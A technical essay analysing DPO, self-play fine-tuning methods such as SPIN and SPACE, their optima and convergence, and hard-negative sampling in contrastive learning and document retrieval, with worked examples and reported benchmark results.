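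The difference between the two divergences also has no minimum, because a model can keep lowering it by making invented percentages less and less likely. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed self-play fine-tuning. They observe that with a linear loss, the score of the rejected answers would fall without limit. They therefore chose the logistic loss that DPO also uses, which gives each pair of answers less weight as the margin between their scores grows. Their method also keeps the previous round's answers alongside the new ones, so some of its rejected answers come from an older copy of the model.

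### Where training would end

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, we can work out exactly where DPO would end up. Take two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, and suppose that one came from $p$ and the other, independently, from $q$. The probability that $a$ is the chosen one is proportional to $p(a)q(b)$, and the probability that $b$ is the chosen one is proportional to $p(b)q(a)$. The true odds in favour of $a$ are therefore

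$$\frac{p(a)/q(a)}{p(b)/q(b)}$$

DPO predicts these odds as $\exp(\beta[s_\theta(a)-s_\theta(b)])$, where $s_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the model to its reference. The loss is lowest when the prediction is correct for every pair, which requires $\beta s_\theta$ to equal $\log(p/q)$ plus a constant. Solving for the model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

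Chen and colleagues proved this result for rejected answers from the model at the start of each round, and Pan and colleagues proved it for rejected answers from any source. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, derive the step behind it, a formula for the ratio between any two answers' probabilities at the optimum. The formula requires every answer to have a nonzero probability under all three distributions. It doesn't require anyone to have preferred the chosen answers, since the labels here depend only on where each answer came from.

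When the rejected answers come from the reference model, the example gives these results.

| Answer | Teacher | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents percentages | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.000 |
| Names buses, without figures | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Opens by admitting it lacks current data | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.95 |

With $\beta=1$, the model learns the teacher's distribution, as in noise-contrastive estimation. With smaller values, the exponent magnifies the difference between the teacher and the old model. With $\beta=0.1$, the disclaimer's ratio of 2 becomes $2^{10}=1024$. The disclaimer then appears in 95% of answers, even though the teacher gives it only 20% of the time, because it best distinguishes the teacher from the old model. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025), which applies a related loss to image generators,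 derives the same formula and warns that the optimum may "overshoot" the data when $\beta$ is below one.

The overshoot is so large that a model DPO had trained perfectly on the teacher's answers would resemble the teacher much less than it did before training. The divergence from the teacher, with the model as the first argument, is about 0.09 for the untrained model and about 1.38 at the optimum for $\beta=0.1$.

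Pan and colleagues also show that the optimum minimises a combination of three divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If we substitute $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the last two terms combine and leave

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\beta=1$, the objective depends only on closeness to the teacher. With $\beta=0.1$, it also rewards distance from the old model, nine-tenths as strongly as it penalises distance from the teacher. This is a precise form of the distance reading, and developers do use $\beta=0.1$.

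But the teacher still determines what replaces the old habit. Suppose a different teacher invents percentages just as often, names buses half the time and gives the disclaimer a tenth of the time. With the same rejected answers and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model drops the same habit as before, but now it names buses in 99.8% of its answers. At the optimum, the model exaggerates the difference between the teacher's answers and the rejected ones. It will exaggerate whatever distinguishes them most sharply, whether that is honesty or a stock phrase.

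The formula also qualifies Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. Their supporting argument assumes $\beta=1$ and rejections from the reference model, in which case the optimum is the teacher. But their experiments use $\beta=0.1$, where the optimum can lie far beyond the teacher and can be better or worse. Geng and colleagues' model went well past its examples, writing 81 headings after training on chosen answers that had three.

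Still, the chosen answers mattered more in Pan and colleagues' experiments. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answers from low to best quality, while keeping the worst answers as the rejected ones, raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best answers as chosen and varied the rejected ones, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. The formula by itself doesn't predict this asymmetry, because $\log p$ and $\log q$ have equal and opposite weight in it. Their explanation is that two sources of rejected answers can differ greatly on answers the teacher rarely gives but have similar ratios elsewhere.

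### Why real training ends somewhere else

No one trains a language model to this optimum, which for long answers would put almost all the probability on whichever answer had the highest density ratio. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each 10% more probable under the teacher than under the old model. Its density ratio is about 190 million, and with $\beta=0.1$ the formula raises that to the tenth power, which gives a number with 83 digits.

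These ratios can't be estimated from a typical dataset anyway, because it has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, so the chosen answer has won every comparison it was in. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if each answer's probability could change separately, a gradient step would raise it whenever the answer's observed win rate was higher than the rate the model predicts. When the observed rate is 100%, the predicted rate is always lower. The margin between the two answers can therefore grow without limit, though the pair's weight in the gradient keeps shrinking, and the result depends on when the developer stops training.

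Even with unlimited data, the result depends on when training stops. Suppose each answer in the example has its own score and training follows the average gradient with $\beta=0.1$. The model first passes close to the teacher, with probabilities of about 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. It then overshoots, and the probability of the answer that names buses rises to about two-thirds. The disclaimer becomes the most common answer only after more than ten times as much training as it took to get close to the teacher.

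This order follows from the changing weights. At first, the pairs that reject invented percentages have the most influence, and they favour both naming buses and giving a disclaimer. As the margins of these pairs grow, their weights fall, and the weaker contrast between buses and the disclaimer has more influence. The same data and the same $\beta$ could therefore produce a model that resembles the teacher, one that mostly names buses or one that nearly always gives a disclaimer.

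*Direct Discriminative Optimization* reports similar problems with images. The log-probability of an image can reach magnitudes around a thousand, which makes the gradient vanish, so the method scales the log-ratio by a small $\beta$, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The adjusted training gives useful gradients early on but doesn't converge to the data, so the method uses the best model from each round as the reference for the next.

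Real models also can't adjust each answer separately, because they use the same parameters for every answer. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more probable and the rejected one less probable. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable, although it wasn't in the data. When they took one step on the whole dataset at once, many chosen answers became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop, called likelihood displacement, partly to correlations in meaning between answers, because an update that lowers the probability of one answer can also lower the probability of similar ones.

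Their analysis also shows that DPO doesn't control how much total probability the sampled answers get. The loss compares only answers that appear in the data, so it can fix their probabilities relative to one another but not their sum. A model could have exactly the right ratios among the sampled answers and still give most of its probability to answers that nobody sampled. Self-generated rejections reduce this risk because they tend to be answers that had high probability under the model before training, but a few samples per prompt leave most possible answers uncovered.

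### Differential information

Won and colleagues analyse DPO through the change from one model to another. They define the differential information distribution from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$ by dividing the second model's probabilities by the first's and normalising the result:

$$d(y) = \frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

In Bayesian terms, if we treat the reference model as the prior and the new model as the posterior after learning some fact about the answer, $d$ describes which answers fit that fact. For example, if training made safe sentences more probable, $d$ would be the distribution of safe sentences. For the change from the old Southampton model to the teacher, $d$ is 1/6 for invented percentages, 1/3 for buses and 1/2 for the disclaimer, even though the disclaimer is the teacher's rarest answer.

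Won and colleagues also connect $d$ to likelihood displacement through its entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. They argue that learning high-entropy information flattens the model's distribution and takes probability from its peaks, where chosen answers often lie. For a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback, they estimated the entropy of the information in the preferences at 464 to 696 nats (a unit of information), against 375 for the reference model. The chosen answers did become less probable during DPO. They also built a variant of DPO that raises the probability of chosen answers while lowering or holding down that of rejected ones. Models trained with this variant learned lower-entropy information in most comparisons and answered factual questions better, but mostly did worse at following general instructions.

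The pattern is suggestive, but the variant changes more than entropy, and Won and colleagues support the link between entropy and flattening with a qualitative argument rather than a proof. Displacement can also happen without high entropy. At the Southampton optimum for $\beta=0.1$, the differential information has an entropy of only 0.09 nats, compared with 0.90 for the old model, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers still falls from $-1.15$ to $-4.91$. It falls because the teacher usually gives one of the two answers that training has made rare.

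Their account also yields a formula for the ideal rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answers come from the reference model and the developer wants to reach a target $\pi^*$. The rejected answers should then come from

$$q(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

This is the formula for the optimum with $p=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, solved for $q$. Under it, the rejected answers slightly exaggerate whatever the target should do less often. Won and colleagues tested the formula on artificial distributions built to satisfy its assumptions, and DPO converged to the target. If the rejected answers were also unfiltered samples from the reference model, the chosen and rejected answers would have the same distribution and the model would have nothing to learn.

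In self-play fine-tuning, a teacher or a dataset supplies the chosen answers instead. Solving for $q$ again, with the teacher as both the source of chosen answers and the target, gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}$$

The ideal rejected answers are the old model's own when $\beta=1$, but are distributed almost like the teacher's when $\beta=0.1$. In the example, their probabilities at $\beta=0.1$ would be 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, compared with the teacher's 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The old model's answers differ from the teacher's far more than this, so training on them to the optimum overshoots. A developer can't simply sample the ideal answers from the old model, because they would have to come from a model that already nearly matches the teacher.

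## Repeated rounds against the model's own answers

If the ideal rejected answers must come from a model that nearly matches the teacher, a developer can try to get closer to such answers by training in rounds. After each round, the updated model answers the same prompts, and its new answers become the rejected answers for the next round. The chosen answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues introduced this procedure for language models in January 2024 as self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

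### The game behind SPIN

The derivation starts from a game between two copies of one model. The main player learns a score $f(x,y)$ that is high for answers from the dataset and low for answers from the previous round's model, $\pi_t$. The opponent then looks for a policy whose answers get high scores, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ holding it near $\pi_t$. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(f/\beta)$. If $f$ has the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, that best policy is $\pi_\theta$ itself, so one model can play both parts and a single loss can train it:

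$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

This is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model. After each round, the new model replaces $\pi_t$ both as the reference and as the source of rejected answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that if $\pi_t$ already matches the data distribution $p$, it minimises its own loss and the next round changes nothing. If $\pi_t$ doesn't match $p$, there is some $\beta$ for which it doesn't minimise the loss. They conclude that training stops only when the two distributions are the same.

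At that end point, each property of the chosen answers, including any cues to their source, appears exactly as often in the model's answers. If a fifth of the chosen answers contain a bluff, so do a fifth of the model's. The model can't acquire a value that the data lack, and Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed target limits what it can become. They describe the target answers as human, although OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat answers.

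The SPIN experiments reported in early 2024 started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and they reused 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Giving the starting model another epoch (one pass through the data) of supervised fine-tuning instead lowered its average to 57.23. A Zephyr model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 averaged 61.31.

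The gains shrank in later rounds, but so did the training steps. Chen and colleagues cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round onward. In the fourth round, they also raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, and the average rose by only 0.19. The model may have reached its target, or these settings may have kept it from changing much.

One sample prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, another English town, compares with growth in nearby towns. The dataset's answer says it lacks the latest data and suggests official sources. The original model claimed that Horsham was growing "significantly" faster. After one round, the model began by saying that it lacked the data. After three rounds it still began that way, but then cited a 2019 report by PwC, an accounting firm, with projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. If those figures are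 invented, the model had learned to include the disclaimer but not to avoid unsupported claims. One example doesn't show how common this was.

### Whether the rounds converge

A proof that training stops at the data distribution doesn't guarantee that training gets there. The optimum of a single round is proportional to $\pi_t(p/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$, as for DPO with self-generated rejections. Taking logarithms shows what happens to the remaining error:

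$$\log\frac{p}{\pi_{t+1}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{p}{\pi_t} + \text{constant}$$

Each round trained to its optimum multiplies the error by $1-1/\beta$. In the three-answer Southampton example, the model initially invents percentages 60% of the time and the teacher 40%. The model's probability of inventing percentages then changes as follows.

| $\beta$ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
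|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the second round returns the model exactly to its starting point. With $\beta=0.1$, the first round nearly eliminates invented percentages, so the second round's rejected answers are mostly disclaimers. The teacher invents percentages far more often than the model does after the first round, so the second round overcorrects toward inventing them.

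Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that SPIN converges when $\beta$ is at least one. The recursion also converges when $\beta$ is between one half and one, overshooting by less each time, but below one half the error grows. SPIN's usual setting of 0.1 is in the unstable range. Real training stops long before reaching each round's optimum, so its swings are smaller than those in the table. Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ as the model approaches the data.

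### SPACE: two terms instead of a gap

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, went back to noise-contrastive estimation for a steadier objective. Let $s(x,y)=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, and let the model write $\mu$ answers for each answer in the dataset. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s(x,y_c)-\log\mu) + \mu\log\sigma(\log\mu - s(x,y_r))\big]$$

SPACE uses Gutmann and Hyvärinen's classification objective, with the previous round's model as the noise. SPIN's loss stays the same if the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers both fall by five. With $\mu=1$ and both log-ratios starting at zero, the same fall would raise the SPACE loss from 1.39 to 5.01, almost all of it from the chosen answer.

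Wang and colleagues prove three theorems. The first concerns the direction of training, which is

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPACE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \frac{\mu\pi_t}{\pi_\theta+\mu\pi_t}\,\big(p-\pi_\theta\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

(The printed theorem has $\pi_t$ inside the brackets, but this should be $\pi_\theta$, as in its proof.) Training makes an answer more likely if the data give it more probability than the current model does, whether it was chosen or rejected. For example, the original Southampton model names buses in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 40%, so naming buses becomes more common, even though many rejected answers do it.

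According to the second theorem, the loss is lowest when the model matches the data. According to the third, a model that matches the data still matches it after another round. These theorems assume unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The third doesn't distinguish SPACE from SPIN, which has the same property.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. Before this training, the model's average was 48.42.

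| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |

About half of SPACE's total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. GSM8K alone accounted for about three-quarters of SPIN's fall after the third round. The methods were closer on Zephyr. SPIN peaked at 48.25 in the third round, when SPACE scored 48.46. By the fifth round, SPIN had fallen to 47.26 and SPACE had risen to 49.00.

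Using three of the model's own answers for each chosen answer raised SPACE's first-round average on Mistral from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83. The extra answers may have made early learning more efficient without improving the third-round score.

SPACE clearly did better than SPIN in these runs. Unlike SPIN, it treats the answers separately and has no $\beta$, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to 1. If the SPIN runs used the original value of 0.1, some of SPACE's advantage could come from the difference in scale. A SPIN run with $\beta=1$ would help separate the effects of these two differences.

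### The falling probability of the chosen answers

Wang and colleagues also found that during the first round on Mistral, the log-ratio of the chosen answers fell under SPIN. The margin grew only because the log-ratio of the model's own answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the log-ratio of the chosen answers rose in the first round and then stayed near zero in later rounds.

This fall is more informative than it may look, because the average log-ratio over the data equals a difference between two divergences:

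$$\mathbb{E}_p[s] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The log-ratio starts each round at zero. When its average over the chosen answers becomes negative, the model is further from those answers than when the round began, as measured by the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. This effect is called likelihood displacement. During that round at least, SPIN moved the model away from its old answers without moving it towards the chosen ones, which fits the distance reading better than the claim that the model was learning to match the data.

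*Triplets Better Than Pairs* presents a related observation as a fault in SPIN. In nearly half of the training pairs, the chosen answer had the higher log-ratio but the lower probability. This proportion alone isn't evidence of failure. If a model matched the data perfectly, both answers would come from the same distribution, so the chosen answer would still have the lower probability in about half of all pairs.

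### Does the objective become vacuous?

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to its objective. They argue that as the model improves, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers closes and the loss becomes a constant, so any setting of the parameters counts as optimal. Their example is a pair of identical answers, for which the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters.

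But two equal distributions rarely produce identical answers. Suppose the Southampton model has matched the teacher exactly. Two independent draws then give the same answer 36% of the time, and for long answers with many possible wordings the figure would be close to zero. When the answers differ, either one is equally likely to be the chosen one. If a change to the model gives the pair a margin of $m$ in one order, it gives a margin of $-m$ in the other, and the average loss is

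$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big] \geq \log 2$$

The two sides are equal only when $m=0$. With $m=1$, for example, the average loss is 0.813, compared with a minimum of 0.693. The loss is therefore still lowest when all the log-ratios are equal and the model stays as it is. Chen and colleagues used this symmetry in their original proof.

Part of the confusion may come from how Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss. They give it as $\ell(a)-\ell(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the scaled log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, but SPIN uses $\ell(a-b)$. Their version would indeed become constant when the distributions match, because its two averages cancel. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which shares several authors with *SPACE*, gives the correct loss but repeats the argument from identical answers.

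In some tasks, the model's answers often match the reference answers exactly. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to turning ordinary requests into spreadsheet formulas, and between 71% and 76% of the model's own formulas were identical to the reference. These identical pairs have no gradient under SPIN's loss, but they didn't prevent the model from learning from the other pairs or cause a collapse. Accuracy on a test from outside the training domain rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds, then stayed within a few tenths of a point.

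### What instability remains

The minimum exists, but it is very shallow when $\beta$ is small, so the model can drift far from it with almost no increase in loss. Near the minimum, a difference of one between two answers' log-ratios raises the average loss on that pair by about 0.12 when $\beta=1$, but by only 0.00125 when $\beta=0.1$.

Limited data make drift likely. Even if the model already matches the data, its updates cancel only on average over all possible answers. With only one chosen answer per prompt in the dataset, the model can keep lowering its loss by memorising which answers were chosen. SPACE has the same weakness.

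Another problem, according to Li and colleagues, is that nothing limits the size of SPIN's log-ratios. In their runs, the size of the gradient fell from around $10^4$ early in training to around $10^{-4}$. Their alternative uses a squared loss that pulls the scaled log-ratio towards 0.5 for chosen answers and $-0.5$ for the model's own. Its gradients mostly stayed between 10 and 100.

They also reran SPIN and SPACE for three rounds, using five random seeds. These are the two methods' average scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

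| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 3 | SPACE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |

SPIN improved slowly and ended about level with supervised fine-tuning. SPACE led SPIN by 0.3 to 0.9 points, against 2.5 points at the same stage in the original Mistral experiment. The two experiments used different benchmarks, and this one left out IFEval, where SPACE had gained most. On GSM8K, which Li and colleagues tested separately, Mistral scored 39.1 after SPIN and 39.5 after SPACE. SPACE's large advantage in the original experiment therefore probably depends on the model, the settings and the choice of tests. When Li and colleagues ran their own method for six rounds on Qwen3 4B, its average score levelled off after the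 third. They attribute this to the limit set by the data the model was trained to imitate.

### Fresh rejections or old ones

Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested whether a new round is necessary by comparing a second round on new rejected answers with extra epochs on the first round's. In both tests, the extra epochs raised the score at first, but it levelled off below the second round's. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to stale rejected answers. This makes sense in theory, because the old answers have become noise that is too easy to tell apart from the preferred answers.

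But besides changing the rejected answers, a second round replaces the reference model, which resets every log-ratio to zero and every weight to one half. In SPIN, the second round also keeps the first round's rejected answers, so it trains on twice as many pairs. The comparison is good evidence for starting a new round, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh answers. *SODA* reports the opposite result on resampling. For SPIN, a cleaner test would update the reference model but keep the same rejected answers.

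Old answers may also be useful. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds a second comparison, in which the current model's answer is chosen and the original model's answer is rejected. After five rounds, Zephyr averaged 43.47 on ten benchmarks with this comparison and 41.79 without it. The difference was largest in the second round, at 42.56 against 39.45, and nearly nine-tenths of that gap came from GSM8K and IFEval.

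That second comparison includes no dataset answers, so it directly rewards moving further from the original model. The method also drops the reference model from its loss. By the symmetry argument above, if the model matched the data, the main comparison would push it away from the data distribution and towards giving all the sampled answers equal probability. Convergence to the chosen answers therefore can't explain the method's steady scores.

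## Hard negatives: when difficult contrasts help

The case for repeated rounds of self-play rests on the idea that a model learns more from negative examples it can't easily distinguish from positive ones. Researchers in face recognition and document search have tested this idea for over a decade, and difficult negatives often help their models. But "difficult" means something different in those fields than it does for a language model's own answers.

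### Easy, semi-hard and hard

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into an embedding, here a point on a sphere in 128 dimensions. Photographs of one person should lie close together, and photographs of different people should lie further apart. Training uses triplets: an anchor photograph $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of someone else. If $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings, the loss for a triplet is

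$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

Suppose the positive lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor. Negatives then fall into three bands.

| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 0.7 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Hard | below 0.5 | above 0.2 |

Easy negatives produce no gradient, so they only slow training. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched each batch of about 1,800 photographs for hard ones. But they found that choosing the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding.

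This can happen because collapsing lowers the loss on hard negatives. If all the embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. That is lower than the loss for a triplet with a hard negative but higher than for one with a semi-hard negative, so collapsing raises the loss on semi-hard negatives. Schroff and colleagues used semi-hard negatives to reduce the risk, and their system reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test. They also warned that mislabelled and badly lit or blurred faces would dominate the hardest examples in a full dataset.

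Search engineers still use a similar rule. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is less than 95% of the positive's, to avoid false negatives, which are acceptable items labeled as negatives.

### A setting for hardness

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, made hardness adjustable. They worked with unlabelled images, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor and the negatives are other images. Ordinary methods draw negatives from the data distribution $p$. Robinson and colleagues favour images that the model currently places near the anchor $x$:

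$$q_\kappa(u) \propto p(u)\,\exp\big(\kappa\, f(x)\cdot f(u)\big)$$

The inner product $f(x)\cdot f(u)$ is large when two embeddings point in similar directions. The hardness parameter $\kappa$ controls how strongly the inner product affects an image's weight. (The original notation is $\beta$, which is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) With $\kappa=0$, every image keeps its ordinary weight. With $\kappa=1$, an image whose inner product with the anchor is 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally common image whose inner product is 0, and with $\kappa=2$ it gets about 55 times as much. The method reweights images already in the batch, so it needs no search. It also subtracts an estimate of the contribution from images that belong to the anchor's own class.

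As $\kappa$ grows, the loss approaches that of the worst possible negatives. Robinson and colleagues prove that the best embedding for this worst case puts each class at a single point and spaces the classes as far apart as possible. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which training could reach such an arrangement when the negatives were suitably hard and the embeddings had limited length.

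With 510 negatives per image, using hard negatives raised accuracy over SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100, but did not improve it on CIFAR-10. On STL10, training with hard negatives took only 60 epochs to match the accuracy SimCLR reached in 400.

Higher values of $\kappa$ didn't always give better results. When Robinson and colleagues used class labels to pick the positives, which also improved the correction for same-class images, accuracy rose with $\kappa$ and then levelled off. They suggest that high $\kappa$ does harm mainly because so many of the nearest "negatives" belong to the anchor's own class, rather than because hard negatives are harmful in themselves.

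### Drawing negatives from the model

*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (Zhang and Stratos, 2021) defines a hard negative as a wrong label that the model scores highly, which is closer to a language model's own answer. The paper's task is entity linking, which matches a phrase in a text to the right entry among tens of thousands. Full cross-entropy, the loss that maximum likelihood minimises, compares the right entry with all the others. This takes a lot of computation, so developers usually compare the right entry with a small sample of negatives.

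The sample changes the gradient. Zhang and Stratos prove that the bias, meaning the full gradient minus the expected gradient from the sample, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)\Big]$$

where $s_\theta$ is the model's score for a label and $p_\theta$ is the probability it gives that label among all labels. The term $\gamma_\theta$ is the probability that the label gets into the sample and the model then picks it from the sample.

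Suppose there are 1,000 entries. The model gives the correct entry a probability of 0.6 and a confusingly similar one 0.3, and the other 998 share the remaining 0.1. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes the two highest scores.

| Source of negatives | Right entry | Similar entry |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 wrong entries (full cross-entropy) | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| One wrong entry, drawn from the model | +0.25 | −0.25 |
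| One wrong entry, drawn at random | +0.0005 | −0.0003 |

A random negative is almost never the one entry the model confuses with the correct one, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A negative drawn from the model is that entry three times out of four.

In the entity-linking experiments, the share of phrases whose correct entry appeared among the model's top 64 rose from 81.8% with random negatives to 84.9% with negatives from the model. With a more detailed scoring method, the share rose from 87.6% to 88.7%, and an even mix of both kinds of negatives raised it to 89.6%.

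In one passage, the word "destruction" referred to an event called the Sack of Mournhold. The model trained on random negatives proposed people, places and devices whose names appeared in the passage, while the model trained on hard negatives proposed battles and disasters, including the right one. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching strings was enough to tell the right answer from random negatives in training, but not from hard ones. Difficult contrasts can therefore stop a model from relying on a superficial cue, provided that the negatives share that cue with the right answer.

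They also state that the bias vanishes once the model matches the true distribution, if the negatives are independent samples from the model. A small example contradicts this. Suppose one label is correct 90% of the time and another 10%, and the model assigns them those probabilities. Full cross-entropy then has no gradient. But the positive and the negative come from the same distribution, so when they differ, either label is equally likely to be the positive. The model favours the common label by nine to one, so the loss pushes that label's score down, with a gradient of 0.072. With uniformly random negatives, the gradient would be zero.

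This matters little in entity linking, where one entry is nearly always right, but it matters more for open-ended questions, which have many good answers. DPO avoids the problem when $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because its log-ratio corrects for the distribution they were sampled from, as Ma and Collins's ranking method does.

### Refreshing negatives in document search

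*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong et al., 2020) applies the same idea to search, in a method called ANCE. The model turns queries and documents into embeddings and retrieves the documents nearest to a query. The negatives in training are wrong documents that the model ranks highly. Re-embedding the whole collection after every step would take too much compute, so a parallel process re-embeds it with a recent copy of the model and refreshes the index every 10,000 batches.

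Xiong and colleagues explain why negatives from the current batch work badly. A batch is tiny compared with the collection, and few documents are difficult for any given query, so a batch rarely contains any of the difficult ones. When they checked, the batch negatives included none of the 100 highest-scoring wrong documents. Gradients from ANCE negatives were orders of magnitude larger than those from batch negatives.

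The ANCE paper measures search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which scores a query 1 if the top result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant passage is second, and so on, with 0 if none is in the top ten. ANCE scored 0.330, compared with 0.280 for a model with the same initial training but random negatives, and 0.311 for the best of the other sources of negatives.

Like SPIN, ANCE replaces the old negatives at each refresh with ones that suit the current model. But an ANCE model selects its negatives from the same collection of human-written documents that contains the positives, so authorship doesn't separate the two. In SPIN, the model writes the negatives and someone else writes the positives.

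### When a model writes the negatives

*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested using a language model to write the negatives for training a search model. The generated passages looked harder than those found by keyword search, with an average similarity to the query of 0.631 compared with 0.529. The table gives the trained models' ranking scores (higher is better).

| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
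|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| Found by keyword search | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Keyword search plus generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |

Models trained only on generated negatives could hardly search. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to vague or off-topic passages and partly to signs that the passages were machine-written. Learning to reject machine-written prose does not help a model rank passages written by people. In runs that mixed generated and keyword-search negatives, each generated negative at first had slightly more influence on training than each keyword-search negative. Late in training it had less than a hundredth as much, because the model had learned to recognise it.

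They also report that the gradients from generated negatives stayed large while this happened, and they blame those gradients for the damage. But this loss multiplies each negative's gradient by its influence, so the gradients should have shrunk too, which makes the proposed mechanism less clear than the damage itself.

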